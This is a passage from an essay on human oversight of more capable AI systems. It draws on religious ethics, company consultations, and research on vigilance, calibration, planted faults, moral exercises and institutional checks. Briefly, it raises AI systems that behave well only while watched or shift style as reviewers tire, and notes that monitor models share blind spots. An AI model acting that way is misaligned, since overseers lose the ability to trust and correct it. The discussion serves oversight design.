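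Al-Ghazali required the person who intervenes to be a responsible adult believer with the ability to act. He rejected the view that she must also be morally upright, because the duty would lapse if only the blameless could perform it. He also rejected a general requirement for the ruler's permission. Michael Cook's *Commanding Right and Forbidding Wrong in Islamic Thought* (2000) documents how widely scholars disagreed on such points, particularly about whether private individuals may use force.

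Applied to AI, these conditions would restrict an overseer in useful ways. She could block an output that cheats customers, but not one that merely follows a different school of law from her own. This restraint would prevent some of the conflicts that arise when raters from one group set the rules for another. The jurist al-Mawardi, who died in 1058, reported disagreement about whether even an official inspector could impose his own opinion on a disputed matter. The ban on spying is harder to apply, because checking everything an AI system writes also means reading what its users write, and much of that is private.

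Islamic institutions have begun to address AI. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which came out of a meeting of jurists in Doha, starts from the position that developing and using AI is permissible. The jurists had reviewed ICESCO's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), which 53 member countries of that intergovernmental organisation had approved in March 2025. The charter's supporters present it as a remedy for international charters that do not fully reflect Islamic values.

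### Jewish law on deferring to a higher authority

Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier of Jewish law, required seven qualities even of judges on the smallest regular courts: wisdom, humility, fear of God, contempt for money, love of truth, the affection of other people and a good reputation. Only the first is mainly intellectual. The Mishnah, an older text, warns against judging alone.

A story in the Talmud bears on whether people should defer to a better judge. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure, and a voice from heaven declares him right. The majority still rules against him, reasoning that the law is "not in heaven". Human judges thus keep their authority even when a source they regard as wiser disagrees with them. But elsewhere in the Talmud a heavenly voice does settle which of two schools to follow, and commentators have long debated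 how to reconcile the two passages.

Anyone applying the story to AI would also have to explain why the judges deserve that authority. In the story, their authority comes from a law that God has already given to people to interpret. A hospital committee that outvotes a diagnostic system has no such mandate, and its vote doesn't change whether the patient has a tumour.

The Mishnah also generally exempts someone who relies on the court's mistaken ruling from bringing an offering for the resulting sin, but a scholar who recognises the mistake and follows the ruling anyway is liable. By analogy, a competent overseer could not excuse herself by pointing to the system's recommendation if she had seen that it was wrong. This fits Sterz and colleagues' view that responsibility depends on what the overseer could know. However, the rule could also tempt an employer to appoint someone who knows too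 little to notice mistakes, so it needs to be combined with the qualifications Maimonides requires.

### Buddhist, Confucian and Ubuntu sources

In the early Buddhist discourse *The Inquirer*, the Buddha advises monks how to check whether he is awakened. Since they cannot read his mind, they should watch what he does and listen to what he says. They should ask whether his good conduct has lasted, whether fame has brought out faults in him, and whether he restrains himself out of fear. They can then test his teaching in their own practice.

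This is unusually close to overseeing a more capable system. The method also has the same weakness, since a subject that knows when others are watching can behave well for a long time. In another discourse, the Buddha tells the Kalama people not to accept a claim merely because the speaker seems competent or is their teacher. Many modern readers treat the discourse as a charter for free inquiry, but the scholar-monk Bhikkhu Bodhi objects that it does not make personal judgement the measure of everything. The Buddha also tells the Kalamas to consider what the wise would criticise.

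A Buddhist monk cannot escape responsibility for an act by ordering someone else to do it, because the monastic code treats arranging a killing as seriously as committing one. Monks also answer to their peers, and at the end of the annual rains retreat each monk invites the others to name any fault they have seen, heard of or suspected in him.

In the Confucian tradition, a minister was often wiser than the ruler he served, and his duty was to tell the ruler the truth and oppose him openly when he was wrong. The *Classic of Filial Piety* applies this duty to families and says that obedience alone does not make a son filial.

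Confucian texts give different answers, depending on the person's role, about how to respond when a superior refuses to listen. The *Analects* advises a son to object gently and remain respectful. Mencius thought that a minister from the ruler's family could depose him for grave faults after repeated warnings, while other ministers should leave. Imperial China gave some officials the job of criticising the government, but emperors sometimes punished them for it. A care home might likewise punish an overseer who keeps rejecting rotas.

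An AI system could also take the minister's place, with the overseer as the less capable ruler who must decide when to listen. She would keep her authority but have the difficult task of telling sincere criticism from clever flattery.

Ubuntu is a southern African ethic often summarised as "a person is a person through other persons". In *Toward an African Moral Theory*, Thaddeus Metz (2007) interprets it as a duty to promote relationships in which people identify with each other and show solidarity. On this interpretation, an overseer would need some relationship with the people her decisions affect. A contractor who approves rotas from another country and has never met a resident would lack that relationship, and better data could not supply it.

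African philosophers disagree about how much a community may demand of its members. Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people become persons through their place in a community, while Kwame Gyekye argued that individuals also have rights the community must respect. Kwasi Wiredu described traditional councils that kept talking until everyone could accept a course of action, even if some still thought it mistaken. Critics such as Emmanuel Eze thought he made these councils sound more harmonious than they were. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) applies Ubuntu to AI. It criticises the idea of the person as an isolated rational individual and argues that communities harmed by automated decisions should have a larger say.

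### Consent and public justification

Secular liberal thinkers focus less on a judge's character than on the source of her authority. John Locke argued in 1689 that legislators get their power from the people and cannot transfer it to anyone else. By extension, a legislature would have no right to let an AI system write binding law without retaining control.

John Rawls (1993), in *Political Liberalism*, started from the fact that free people will always disagree about religion and the good life. He concluded that the state may use its power on fundamental matters only according to principles that all reasonable citizens could be expected to endorse. Officials therefore owe the public reasons that do not depend on any one religion or philosophy. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applies similar reasoning to AI and recommends looking for principles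 that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than for the one true morality.

Religious critics, such as the philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff, reply that this demand is unfair to believers, who have to leave out the reasons that matter most to them. Liberals also have to say when the demand applies. Rawls was writing about the state, and a company that sells a chatbot does not normally need its customers to endorse its philosophy. The argument is stronger when a government uses the system, or when people cannot realistically avoid it.

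### What the companies asked religious thinkers

In late March 2026, Anthropic invited about 15 Catholics and Protestants to a private two-day meeting at its headquarters. *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in* (Bryan, 2026) reports that the group included clergy, theologians, academics and business people, and that they discussed, among other topics, how the company's chatbot Claude should respond to people in emotional distress. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* reports that the aim was to refine Claude's constitution, the written principles the company uses in training. A second meeting in late April brought in Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants.

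Anthropic also wanted to discuss whether Claude might be conscious. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report, draws on interviews with 20 religious and philosophical thinkers. Many arrived sceptical and left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few were persuaded. Paragraph 99 of Leo's encyclical rules the idea out. Commenting on that report in *NYT*, Hale (2026) writes that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah saw an advance copy of the encyclical and proposed withdrawing from its launch over this point. Olah ultimately spoke at the launch.

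OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York around the end of April. The faith groups there included the Hindu Temple Society of North America, the Baha'i International Community and the Sikh Coalition. CP24 (2026) reported that the organisers want companies to eventually follow a common set of principles. Rabbi Diana Gerson, who took part, noted that religious communities have different priorities.

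Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes an experiment. Scholars of character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could use during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before consequential actions. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests. The researchers did not yet know how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from pausing to reflect.

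That result is useful, but it concerns the system's character. The traditions' rules for judges apply equally to the people who train Claude and decide when its behaviour is good enough, and improving the model's behaviour does not determine who those people should be.

Companies also risk distorting religious and philosophical traditions when they look for moral principles to extract from them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. In ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), the anthropologist Webb Keane argues that treating religion as a rule book favours traditions based on scripture, especially Judaism, Christianity and Islam, and misrepresents those that centre on ritual or relationships. A Buddhist practice such as inviting criticism from one's peers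 loses most of its point when reduced to a written principle, because people have to carry it out.

### Advice without power

Participants could advise Anthropic, but the company chose whom to invite and what to do with the advice. Brian Patrick Green, a Catholic technology ethicist who attended in March, told Scientific American that people in his meeting wondered what would happen with the information. Critics worry that a company can gain moral credibility from such meetings without giving up any control. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the non-profit Humane Intelligence, called the outreach a distraction "at best". Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that the outreach starts from the assumption that companies will build these systems, when people should be asking whether they want them built.

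Green believes Anthropic is sincere, and argues that religious thinkers would quickly notice if it were not. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks it may be more useful to judge what companies do and what their business rewards. Her approach is better for oversight, because sincere people also give way to pressure. Olah made this point himself at the Vatican, where he acknowledged that every leading AI company has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and asked for informed critics who would say when the companies are failing (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026).

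Such critics need to be free to speak. Many participants in Anthropic's meetings signed agreements not to reveal its unpublished research, and the company asked that key parts of many conversations stay confidential. Anthropic has reason to protect unfinished work, and it might have shown its visitors less without such agreements. But a critic under those terms may be able to warn only the company. The Americans who voted on rules for a chatbot in 2023 had more direct influence than these participants, since Anthropic trained a model on the rules they chose.

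Giving religious leaders more power would raise a different objection, because people of every faith and none use the same chatbots, and most of them never chose these leaders. Many believers also disagree with the leaders of their own religion. Véliz worries that religious language around AI encourages tribal loyalty and makes it easier for company leaders to inspire obedience. A defender of consultation can answer that secular developers are not neutral either, and that leaving religion out would give the developers' views more weight. That is a good argument for hearing religious thinkers alongside others, but not for giving them special authority over a system that everyone uses.

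In *Build an Angel, Not a Demigod*, Bill Drexel of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, makes a bolder case for religion. He proposes giving models a version of original sin, so that they distrust their own apparently good intentions, and using the Hindu idea of dharma to keep them to their proper duties instead of pursuing power. He argues that religious commitment improves people's behaviour more reliably than secular ethics does. Even if he is right about people, a model that has learned religious texts may not have anything like a believer's commitment. His proposal also does not solve the overseer's problem, because someone still has to check whether the model's humility is real.

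### Where the traditions agree and where they conflict

These traditions offer little excuse to an overseer who follows a recommendation she can see is wrong, and she remains responsible even if the adviser is wiser than she is. Leo asks for a person who can justify the decision, the Mishnah holds people liable for following guidance they know is wrong, and Confucian texts expect a minister to object.

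Most of the religious and Confucian sources also expect good judgement to come from a disciplined life as well as knowledge. An attendee of a two-day gathering on AI reported in Religion News Service (2026) that most traditions distinguish reflexive judgement from discernment, which people have to cultivate. Al-Ghazali is a partial exception, since he would let a flawed person intervene, and liberals rely more on fair procedures. Employers can quickly test an overseer's knowledge, but they have no comparable test for humility or love of truth.

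The traditions agree less about whom she answers to. All can accept that she owes the care home's residents an explanation. Many Jews, Christians and Muslims believe she also answers to God, whose law binds her even if the residents and their families consent to something it forbids. Liberals would say she may live by that law herself but may not impose it on residents who reject it.

A terminally ill woman who lives where assisted dying is legal might ask a chatbot how to apply. Many Catholic overseers would want the system to refuse, because they regard helping her as taking part in a grave wrong. Many liberals would consider a refusal an unjustified interference in her life. Referring her to another service would not be an acceptable compromise for many Catholic ethicists, who count a referral as help too.

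A developer could let a Catholic hospital and a secular one configure the system differently. That would settle the matter for staff who share their hospital's view, but not for a patient who disagrees with the only hospital nearby. Someone would also still have to choose what the public version of the chatbot should tell her, and the traditions disagree about whether that choice belongs to religious authorities, the people affected or a public that includes both.

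## How can individuals acquire the capacities they lack?

Many of the traditions expect good judgement to take years to form. A company that appoints overseers this month needs to know what they can learn sooner, and when it would be better to change the job or choose different people. Researchers have run many controlled experiments on finding rare faults, some on confidence, and very few on moral judgement.

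### Rest and fewer requests

Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching his clock with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. Airports also rotate screeners, and European rules normally limit them to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray viewing, but Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) found that trained screeners performed steadily for an hour. Rotation is an easy precaution, but it doesn't remove the difficulty of looking for something that rarely appears.

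An employer can also ask her for fewer decisions. Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that clinicians in clinics became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. Complicated patients trigger more reminders and may also leave clinicians less time to consider each one, so this doesn't prove that fewer reminders would get more attention. In 2025 Anthropic reported that restricting the files and network connections its coding agent could reach had cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. That figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully.

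Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent act freely within set limits and present a finished unit of work for review. The engineer would see how related changes fit together instead of approving them one by one. This is safe only for actions she can still undo when she reviews the work.

### Planting faults

Psychologists have tried many ways to stop people from missing rare targets, including making them wait before answering and showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at. Most had little effect, but adding more targets works better.

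Many airports already use software called Threat Image Projection, which adds a stored picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener straight away whether she caught it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that screeners therefore see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise lack, because real bombs almost never turn up. However, some of the planted images look artificial, and a screener who learns to spot the fakes may get no better at finding real threats.

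Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested planted targets on students who searched for a letter T among many Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed 50 planted targets into 250 ordinary displays, students found more of the real Ts. In a later experiment with two rare targets, T and O, detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6% because students looked at more of the targets. Eye tracking showed that the share they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

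When every planted target was the same letter, students got better at finding that letter but not the other one. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets draw people's eyes towards similar shapes. Feedback helped, but students improved at finding the commonly planted letter even when nobody told them which displays were tests.

Practicing on planted login flaws might therefore make the engineer who reviews patches better at catching login flaws and nothing else. She also can't rely on her experience of human mistakes to decide what to plant. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents are likely to make errors that don't resemble human ones, which reviewers may struggle to identify. Her company could plant faults that its agents have made, but that would leave out the kinds nobody has discovered yet.

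Training people to recognise what is harmless may help them spot unfamiliar faults. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, novices learned 14 categories of permitted items and could then search simulated baggage effectively by ruling out what they recognised. A code reviewer might similarly study correct patches until an unusual one stands out. Correct code varies far more than permitted baggage items, so the method needs to be tested separately on code.

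Planting targets also takes a lot of work at the rate used in the experiments. With one planted target for every five ordinary displays, four of the engineer's 24 daily patches would be fakes, and someone would have to make sure that none of them went live. Planting programs can also be poorly administered. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that airports had not submitted complete results from planted threats in any of the years it examined, which limited the use of those results for training.

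It is also unclear whether planted faults improve people's ability to tell good from bad or only make them readier to object. Earlier experiments that inserted bursts of frequent targets raised both catches and false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no rise in false alarms, but their target was a T, which is easy to recognise once a person looks straight at it. People may look straight at a flawed patch and still not recognise the flaw.

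### Judging before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing looked promising before the disappointing experiment with physicians and heart sounds. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only on request. Taken together, these arrangements led people to accept wrong advice less often than showing them the recommendation and an explanation straight away. People disliked the most effective versions most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

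An overseer needs to accept an AI's correct advice as well as reject its wrong advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They had not become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

That becomes a more serious drawback as the system improves. Suppose the engineer gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right, the system gets 95% right, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23% of questions, and the system will be right in 83% of those disagreements. If she always insists on her own answer, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%. But the disagreements also contain four-fifths of the system's mistakes, so they are a good guide to which cases to recheck.

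Cognitive forcing may therefore be more useful for selecting cases for a second review than for deciding them. The company would need to refer disagreements to the second reviewer automatically, because the radiologists who had committed to an answer first were less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. The company also has to pay the engineer to do the task herself each time, which removes much of the reason for using the system.

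Training people to resist persuasion has a similar weakness. Several research groups have designed games that teach players the tricks of misinformation. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on these games and found that players mainly became more suspicious of all news, true or false. An overseer with the same training might reject a system's honest arguments along with its misleading ones.

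### Learning how much to trust oneself

Well-calibrated confidence is easier to train. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 questions per session, state how likely each answer was to be right, and study detailed feedback. Their calibration improved considerably, mostly after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to others.

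The largest test comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to a training module that took less than an hour and taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues (2016) report that over four years the training improved forecasters' Brier scores by 6% to 11% relative to untrained forecasters, and that practice also helped.

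If the same training worked equally well on the people who judged COVID-19 claims after a debate, their score would improve from 0.231 to between 0.206 and 0.217. That gain would justify an hour of training, but it is much smaller than the gain those judges got from hearing two sides instead of one.

The forecasters eventually found out what had happened, but an overseer of a more capable system often doesn't, so she has no outcomes to check her confidence against. The company could provide some by planting faults, since it knows the right answer to each. Her calibration on planted faults might still mislead her about real ones, because calibration transfers poorly between tasks.

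Calibration also doesn't supply knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about contract law and answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question is perfectly calibrated if the correct answer is yes half the time. She is useful as an overseer only because she will say that somebody else should check.

### Learning from the stronger system

An overseer who lacks subject knowledge could learn it from the system she oversees. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) tests this at the highest level of chess, using AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game without studying human play and became stronger than any person.

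They first had to find something worth teaching. For a given position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity that satisfied

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ is the activity along the preferred line and z⁻ the activity along a rejected one. Such a direction is a candidate for an idea that guides AlphaZero's choice. They kept a candidate only if examples of it helped a weaker version of the program to improve, a test that eliminated 97.6% of candidates. They also dropped those that human games could explain as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

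Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts, without having them explained in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
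| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a small weakness in front of the opponent's king, which let it sacrifice its queen several moves later for a long-term advantage.

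Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles for the same amount of time, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The experiment also used only the small fraction of concepts that had already been taught successfully to another program. It shows that people can learn some of what a superior system knows, but not how much of the rest they could learn.

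Broader evidence comes from Go, a board game in which AI overtook the best players in 2016. Shin and colleagues (2023) examined more than five million moves by professionals over seven decades and found that players made better decisions and more novel moves after AI overtook them. The players had strong programs to practise against, and they learned over years.

In both games, the AI teacher had shown its skill by winning. The chess study counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a reasonable standard because AlphaZero beats everyone. In a field where no win or loss shows whether the AI is right, the same experiment would only measure whether people had come to agree with it. A tax adviser who adopts an AI system's reading of an ambiguous statute may have learned something or may only have been persuaded, and her score would be the same in either case.

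A game's final result gives learners feedback, and other fields vary in how well they can provide a substitute. Mathematicians can check what a system teaches them. Doctors can learn from scans for which a later biopsy settled the diagnosis, even if the system reads scans better than they do. An official who learns education policy from an AI system may wait decades to find out that something it taught was wrong.

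People who learn from the system they oversee pick up its mistakes along with its knowledge, and they can't catch the mistakes they share with it. They would do better to learn from cases with independently established answers, where these exist, than from the system's own explanations.

### Practising moral judgement

Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, designed group sessions to develop overseers' moral judgement. They drew on the way early monastic communities made decisions, in which members listened closely to one another before they settled on anything. The full exercise has three steps:

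1. A moderator explains the aims and presents a concrete AI system. Participants hear that they should draw on their professional experience and personal judgement as well as their technical skill.
2. Each person writes down possible risks by hand, chooses the most serious one, and does the same with recommendations. The group then sits in a circle and everyone reads their notes aloud while the others write down what they hear. Nobody comments. Each person then reads out one recommendation by somebody else that struck them as important.
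3. Participants review their notes for common themes and for isolated concerns that the group might overlook. Small groups discuss a shortlist and may write a new recommendation, and the whole group ranks the results.

The care home could use this for the night rota. A junior night nurse who knows which residents can't use a call button would get as much time to speak as the manager who wants the savings.

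The researchers moderated three pilot studies in 2024. Thirteen employees of an Italian digital services company spent half a day considering a virtual assistant their company was developing. Twenty people at an AI ethics workshop and 15 university students had 90 minutes each to consider an AI tutor, and skipped the third step. Only the employees filled in a questionnaire, and they rated the usefulness of practising their moral abilities at work five out of five. The company used a report of their session in developing the assistant.

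These results show that busy professionals will take such an exercise seriously, but not that it improves anyone's judgement, because nobody measured judgement before and after or compared the exercise with an ordinary meeting. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. The student may have learned from the others or merely given way to them. Some of the company's employees also worried about speaking in front of more senior colleagues. Crafa and Scantamburlo acknowledge that the effect on participants is hard to measure.

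Controlled research on moral education is more encouraging, though it didn't involve overseers. Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985) combined 55 studies and found moderate gains from programmes in which people discussed dilemmas. These gains were on a test of which kinds of reasons people find important, so they don't show that participants would act better. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) measured behaviour after randomly assigning university students to discuss either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Meat fell from 52% to 45% of the first group's campus food purchases, while the second group's share didn't change. Moral discussion can therefore change behaviour, though people who don't already object to eating meat wouldn't consider this change an improvement.

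A test could avoid much of that problem by measuring what overseers notice. Researchers could randomly assign staff to moral exercises or to ordinary meetings of the same length. Some months later, they could give both groups rotas described as scheduling problems and count how many ask what happens to the residents with dementia. People who disagree about the right rota can still agree that an overseer should ask about those residents.

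### Changing the job

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should design oversight work around people's limits instead of expecting overseers to overcome them. They wrote a position paper and did not test any of their proposals, but other researchers have tested some of them in other kinds of work.

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the agent's, or choose when to see it | Controlled experiments with mixed results |
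| Plant known faults, and give a break or retraining to those who miss them | Experiments on visual search support the planting |
| Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Experiments on watchkeeping and baggage screening |
| Group related actions, and let software check what needs no judgement | Drawn from design research |
| Do the underlying task regularly without AI | Drawn from research on lost skills |
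| Track whether reviews get shorter or disagreements rarer | Drawn from research on fatigue |
| Track whether reviewers seek more evidence when stakes rise | New proposal, untested |
| Track whether the agent's style changes as its reviewer tires | New proposal, untested |
| Keep overseers from profiting by approval, and drop output targets | Argument from incentives |

One advantage of breaks, rotation and planted faults is that they don't rely on a tired reviewer to notice that she is tired. Tracking reviewers has drawbacks, which Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to assess performance. A reviewer who knows that her employer times her reviews can also make them look longer by leaving a patch open while she answers her email.

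For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked overseers what would help. Twelve computer scientists and psychologists with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking everything themselves. They found this slow and frustrating, and some said they felt useless.

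The participants then designed their own screens on paper. Two groups removed the button for accepting each mark, because it drew them back into marking. Others sorted answers by the system's confidence or singled out students who had narrowly failed. They also wanted contact with colleagues, and one group added a page for sharing strange answers. Faas and colleagues combined these ideas with an established theory of job satisfaction into 12 points for designers to consider, such as whether the work is varied and whether overseers understand their role.

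Nobody has tested the paper designs, and what makes the work satisfying may not make it effective. One participant felt better than the others after deciding to protect students from unfair failure. An overseer with that aim will correct marks that are too low and leave those that are too high. Sorting by confidence also puts the system's confident mistakes at the bottom of the pile. The workshops are better evidence about motivation than about effectiveness, and they suggest that a new job title alone won't make a skilled person an overseer.

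### Choosing people instead of training them

People differ so much at finding rare targets that choosing those who are already good at it may achieve more than training. In one experiment with 40 people, three found none of the targets and eight found them all. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, gave 141 students a set of short tests and found that five measures, including visual memory, sustained attention and introversion, together explained more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare targets.

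A short version of the same search with frequent targets was by far the best predictor of performance on rare targets. The correlation was 0.67, so the short version alone could explain about 45% of the variation. An employer might therefore learn more from an hour of realistic reviewing, with plenty of known faults, than from a general test. This fits the finding that numeracy and reasoning tests were weak predictors of who could judge an AI model's answers.

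Students' accuracy correlated strongly (0.79) with how long they searched before deciding that no target was present. A company that selects careful reviewers and then rewards them for speed will lose much of the benefit of selecting them.

Selection suits some jobs better than others. *XRIndex* describes a brief test for choosing baggage screeners, which could help when organisers have to recruit many untrained people at once, as they did for the London Olympics in 2012. Visual search has right answers, so an employer can score candidates. Someone designing a test for moral overseers has to decide which answers count as good, and may end up selecting people who share the designer's values. Choosing only the best performers can also produce a team whose members all miss the same things.

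### Raising human ability

Some writers think that ordinary training will never be enough and that people should become more intelligent. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who reviewed possible methods in 2024, argues that having many more exceptionally capable people would improve humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI. On this view, a smarter population could solve alignment problems that today's researchers can't and check more of what AI systems do.

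The most developed biological method is embryo selection, in which parents who use IVF choose among embryos partly by genetic predictions. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) calculated that choosing the best of ten could raise IQ by about 11 points if the predictions were very good. Karavani and colleagues (2019) put the gain at about 2.5 points with the predictors then available. Better predictors would raise that figure, but a child conceived next year could not start work as an overseer until the late 2040s. Editing the genes of adults would be faster if it worked, but nobody has shown that it can raise intelligence safely.

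Drugs act sooner but have smaller effects. Stimulants can keep a tired person alert, which may help on a night shift, but their benefits for healthy, rested people are modest and vary between tasks.

Elon Musk and others propose connecting brains directly to computers so that people can keep up with AI. Implants have already let people with paralysis control a cursor by thought. But Zheng and Meister (2025) estimate that human thought and action proceed at only about ten bits per second, even though the senses take in far more. If they are right, the bottleneck is inside the brain, and a faster connection would not help a healthy person think faster.

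Closer integration with AI could make an engineer more capable but less independent, and the loss would outweigh the gain if her job is to notice when AI is wrong. If an implant or a constant AI adviser supplied her judgement, somebody would have to check that component too.

Critics also object that future children can't consent to enhancement, and that the rich would get it first. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily make people more just, either. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2012) accept this and argue for research into biological ways to improve people's moral dispositions. John Harris replies that such changes could take away the freedom to do wrong, without which doing right has little value. The dispute is still theoretical, since no drug or genetic change reliably makes people better moral judges.

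### What can improve within months

An employer can expect an hour or two of training to measurably improve people's calibration. It can also expect them to get measurably better at finding familiar kinds of fault as soon as it starts planting faults in the work they check. Both skills need regular practice on cases with known answers, and neither transfers well to unfamiliar work. Subject knowledge can grow within months if the learner already has a solid grounding and receives reliable corrections. But the grandmasters still failed to solve more than half of the puzzles after their lessons, and a beginner in contract law would need years to reach the level at which an expert starts.

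Nobody has demonstrated a training method that helps overseers notice unanticipated kinds of fault, resist persuasive but unsound arguments without also resisting sound ones, or make better moral judgements about unfamiliar problems. The experiments on attention lasted minutes or hours, and no trial has tested whether planted faults still keep people attentive over a year of supervising a very reliable agent.

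## Can institutions and monitor models oversee what no single person can?

Most patients could not judge their surgeon's technique even after a training course. They rely on a licensing board to check her qualifications, on her colleagues to review her patients' deaths, and on a court to hear claims of negligence. Societies supervise many specialists this way, and could supervise AI similarly if these arrangements also work on machines.

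### How laypeople supervise experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. She can look at how well each answers the other's arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what qualifications each has, whether either has a stake in the answer, and how often each has been right before. Goldman thought track records might be her best evidence. Even if she can't predict an eclipse herself, she can check whether one happens when an expert said it would.

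Institutions collect this kind of evidence and attach consequences to it, but each arrangement still needs something from the layperson.

| Arrangement | Example | What the layperson still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rival experts | A second doctor's opinion | Tell which doctor met the other's objections |
| Audits | An accountant checks a company's books | Choose an auditor who doesn't depend on the company |
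| Records | A surgeon's death rate | Allow for how ill her patients were |
| Liability | A patient sues after an operation | Notice the harm and trace it to the surgeon |
| Dismissal | A board sacks a chief executive | Decide what counts as failure, and find a replacement |

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings rechecked. The auditors became more truthful and the factories polluted less, though nobody in government had to learn to measure emissions better than the auditors did.

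### Where AI differs from a human expert

A second medical opinion is useful because two doctors tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, fewer than 1% of faults get past all three. If the reviewers are copies of one AI model and always miss the same faults, 20% get past. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 10% get past, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would not bring the figure below 10%.

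Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope, because different models can make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. People can make the same mistakes too. When Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

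Speed also weakens the comparison. A hospital can review a surgeon's results every month because she operates on only a few patients a day. An AI system in 500 hospitals could make the same mistake in all of them before the first review meeting.

A surgeon also has a career to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit or a lost licence can make her careful. An AI system has no income or licence, so the threat has to fall on the company that built or used it. That may work well if a patient can prove that the system caused the harm, but she may not even know that it was involved.

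In other respects, AI is easier to supervise. A hospital can test a system on thousands of past cases before using it, run the same case again with one detail changed, and keep a record of everything it does, which would be impossible with a surgeon. The hospital can also stop using every copy on the same day, if its staff can still do the work themselves.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, the radiologist corrects single reports. In systemic oversight, developers act on trends, and in compliance oversight, compliance officers enforce the rules. One person can have a role in more than one layer.

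The layers of oversight help each other only if information passes between them. A radiologist who notices a fault in an AI system that she can't fix should report it to the developers. If she corrects the resulting error without telling anyone, that patient is safe, but the fault remains and could affect the next one.

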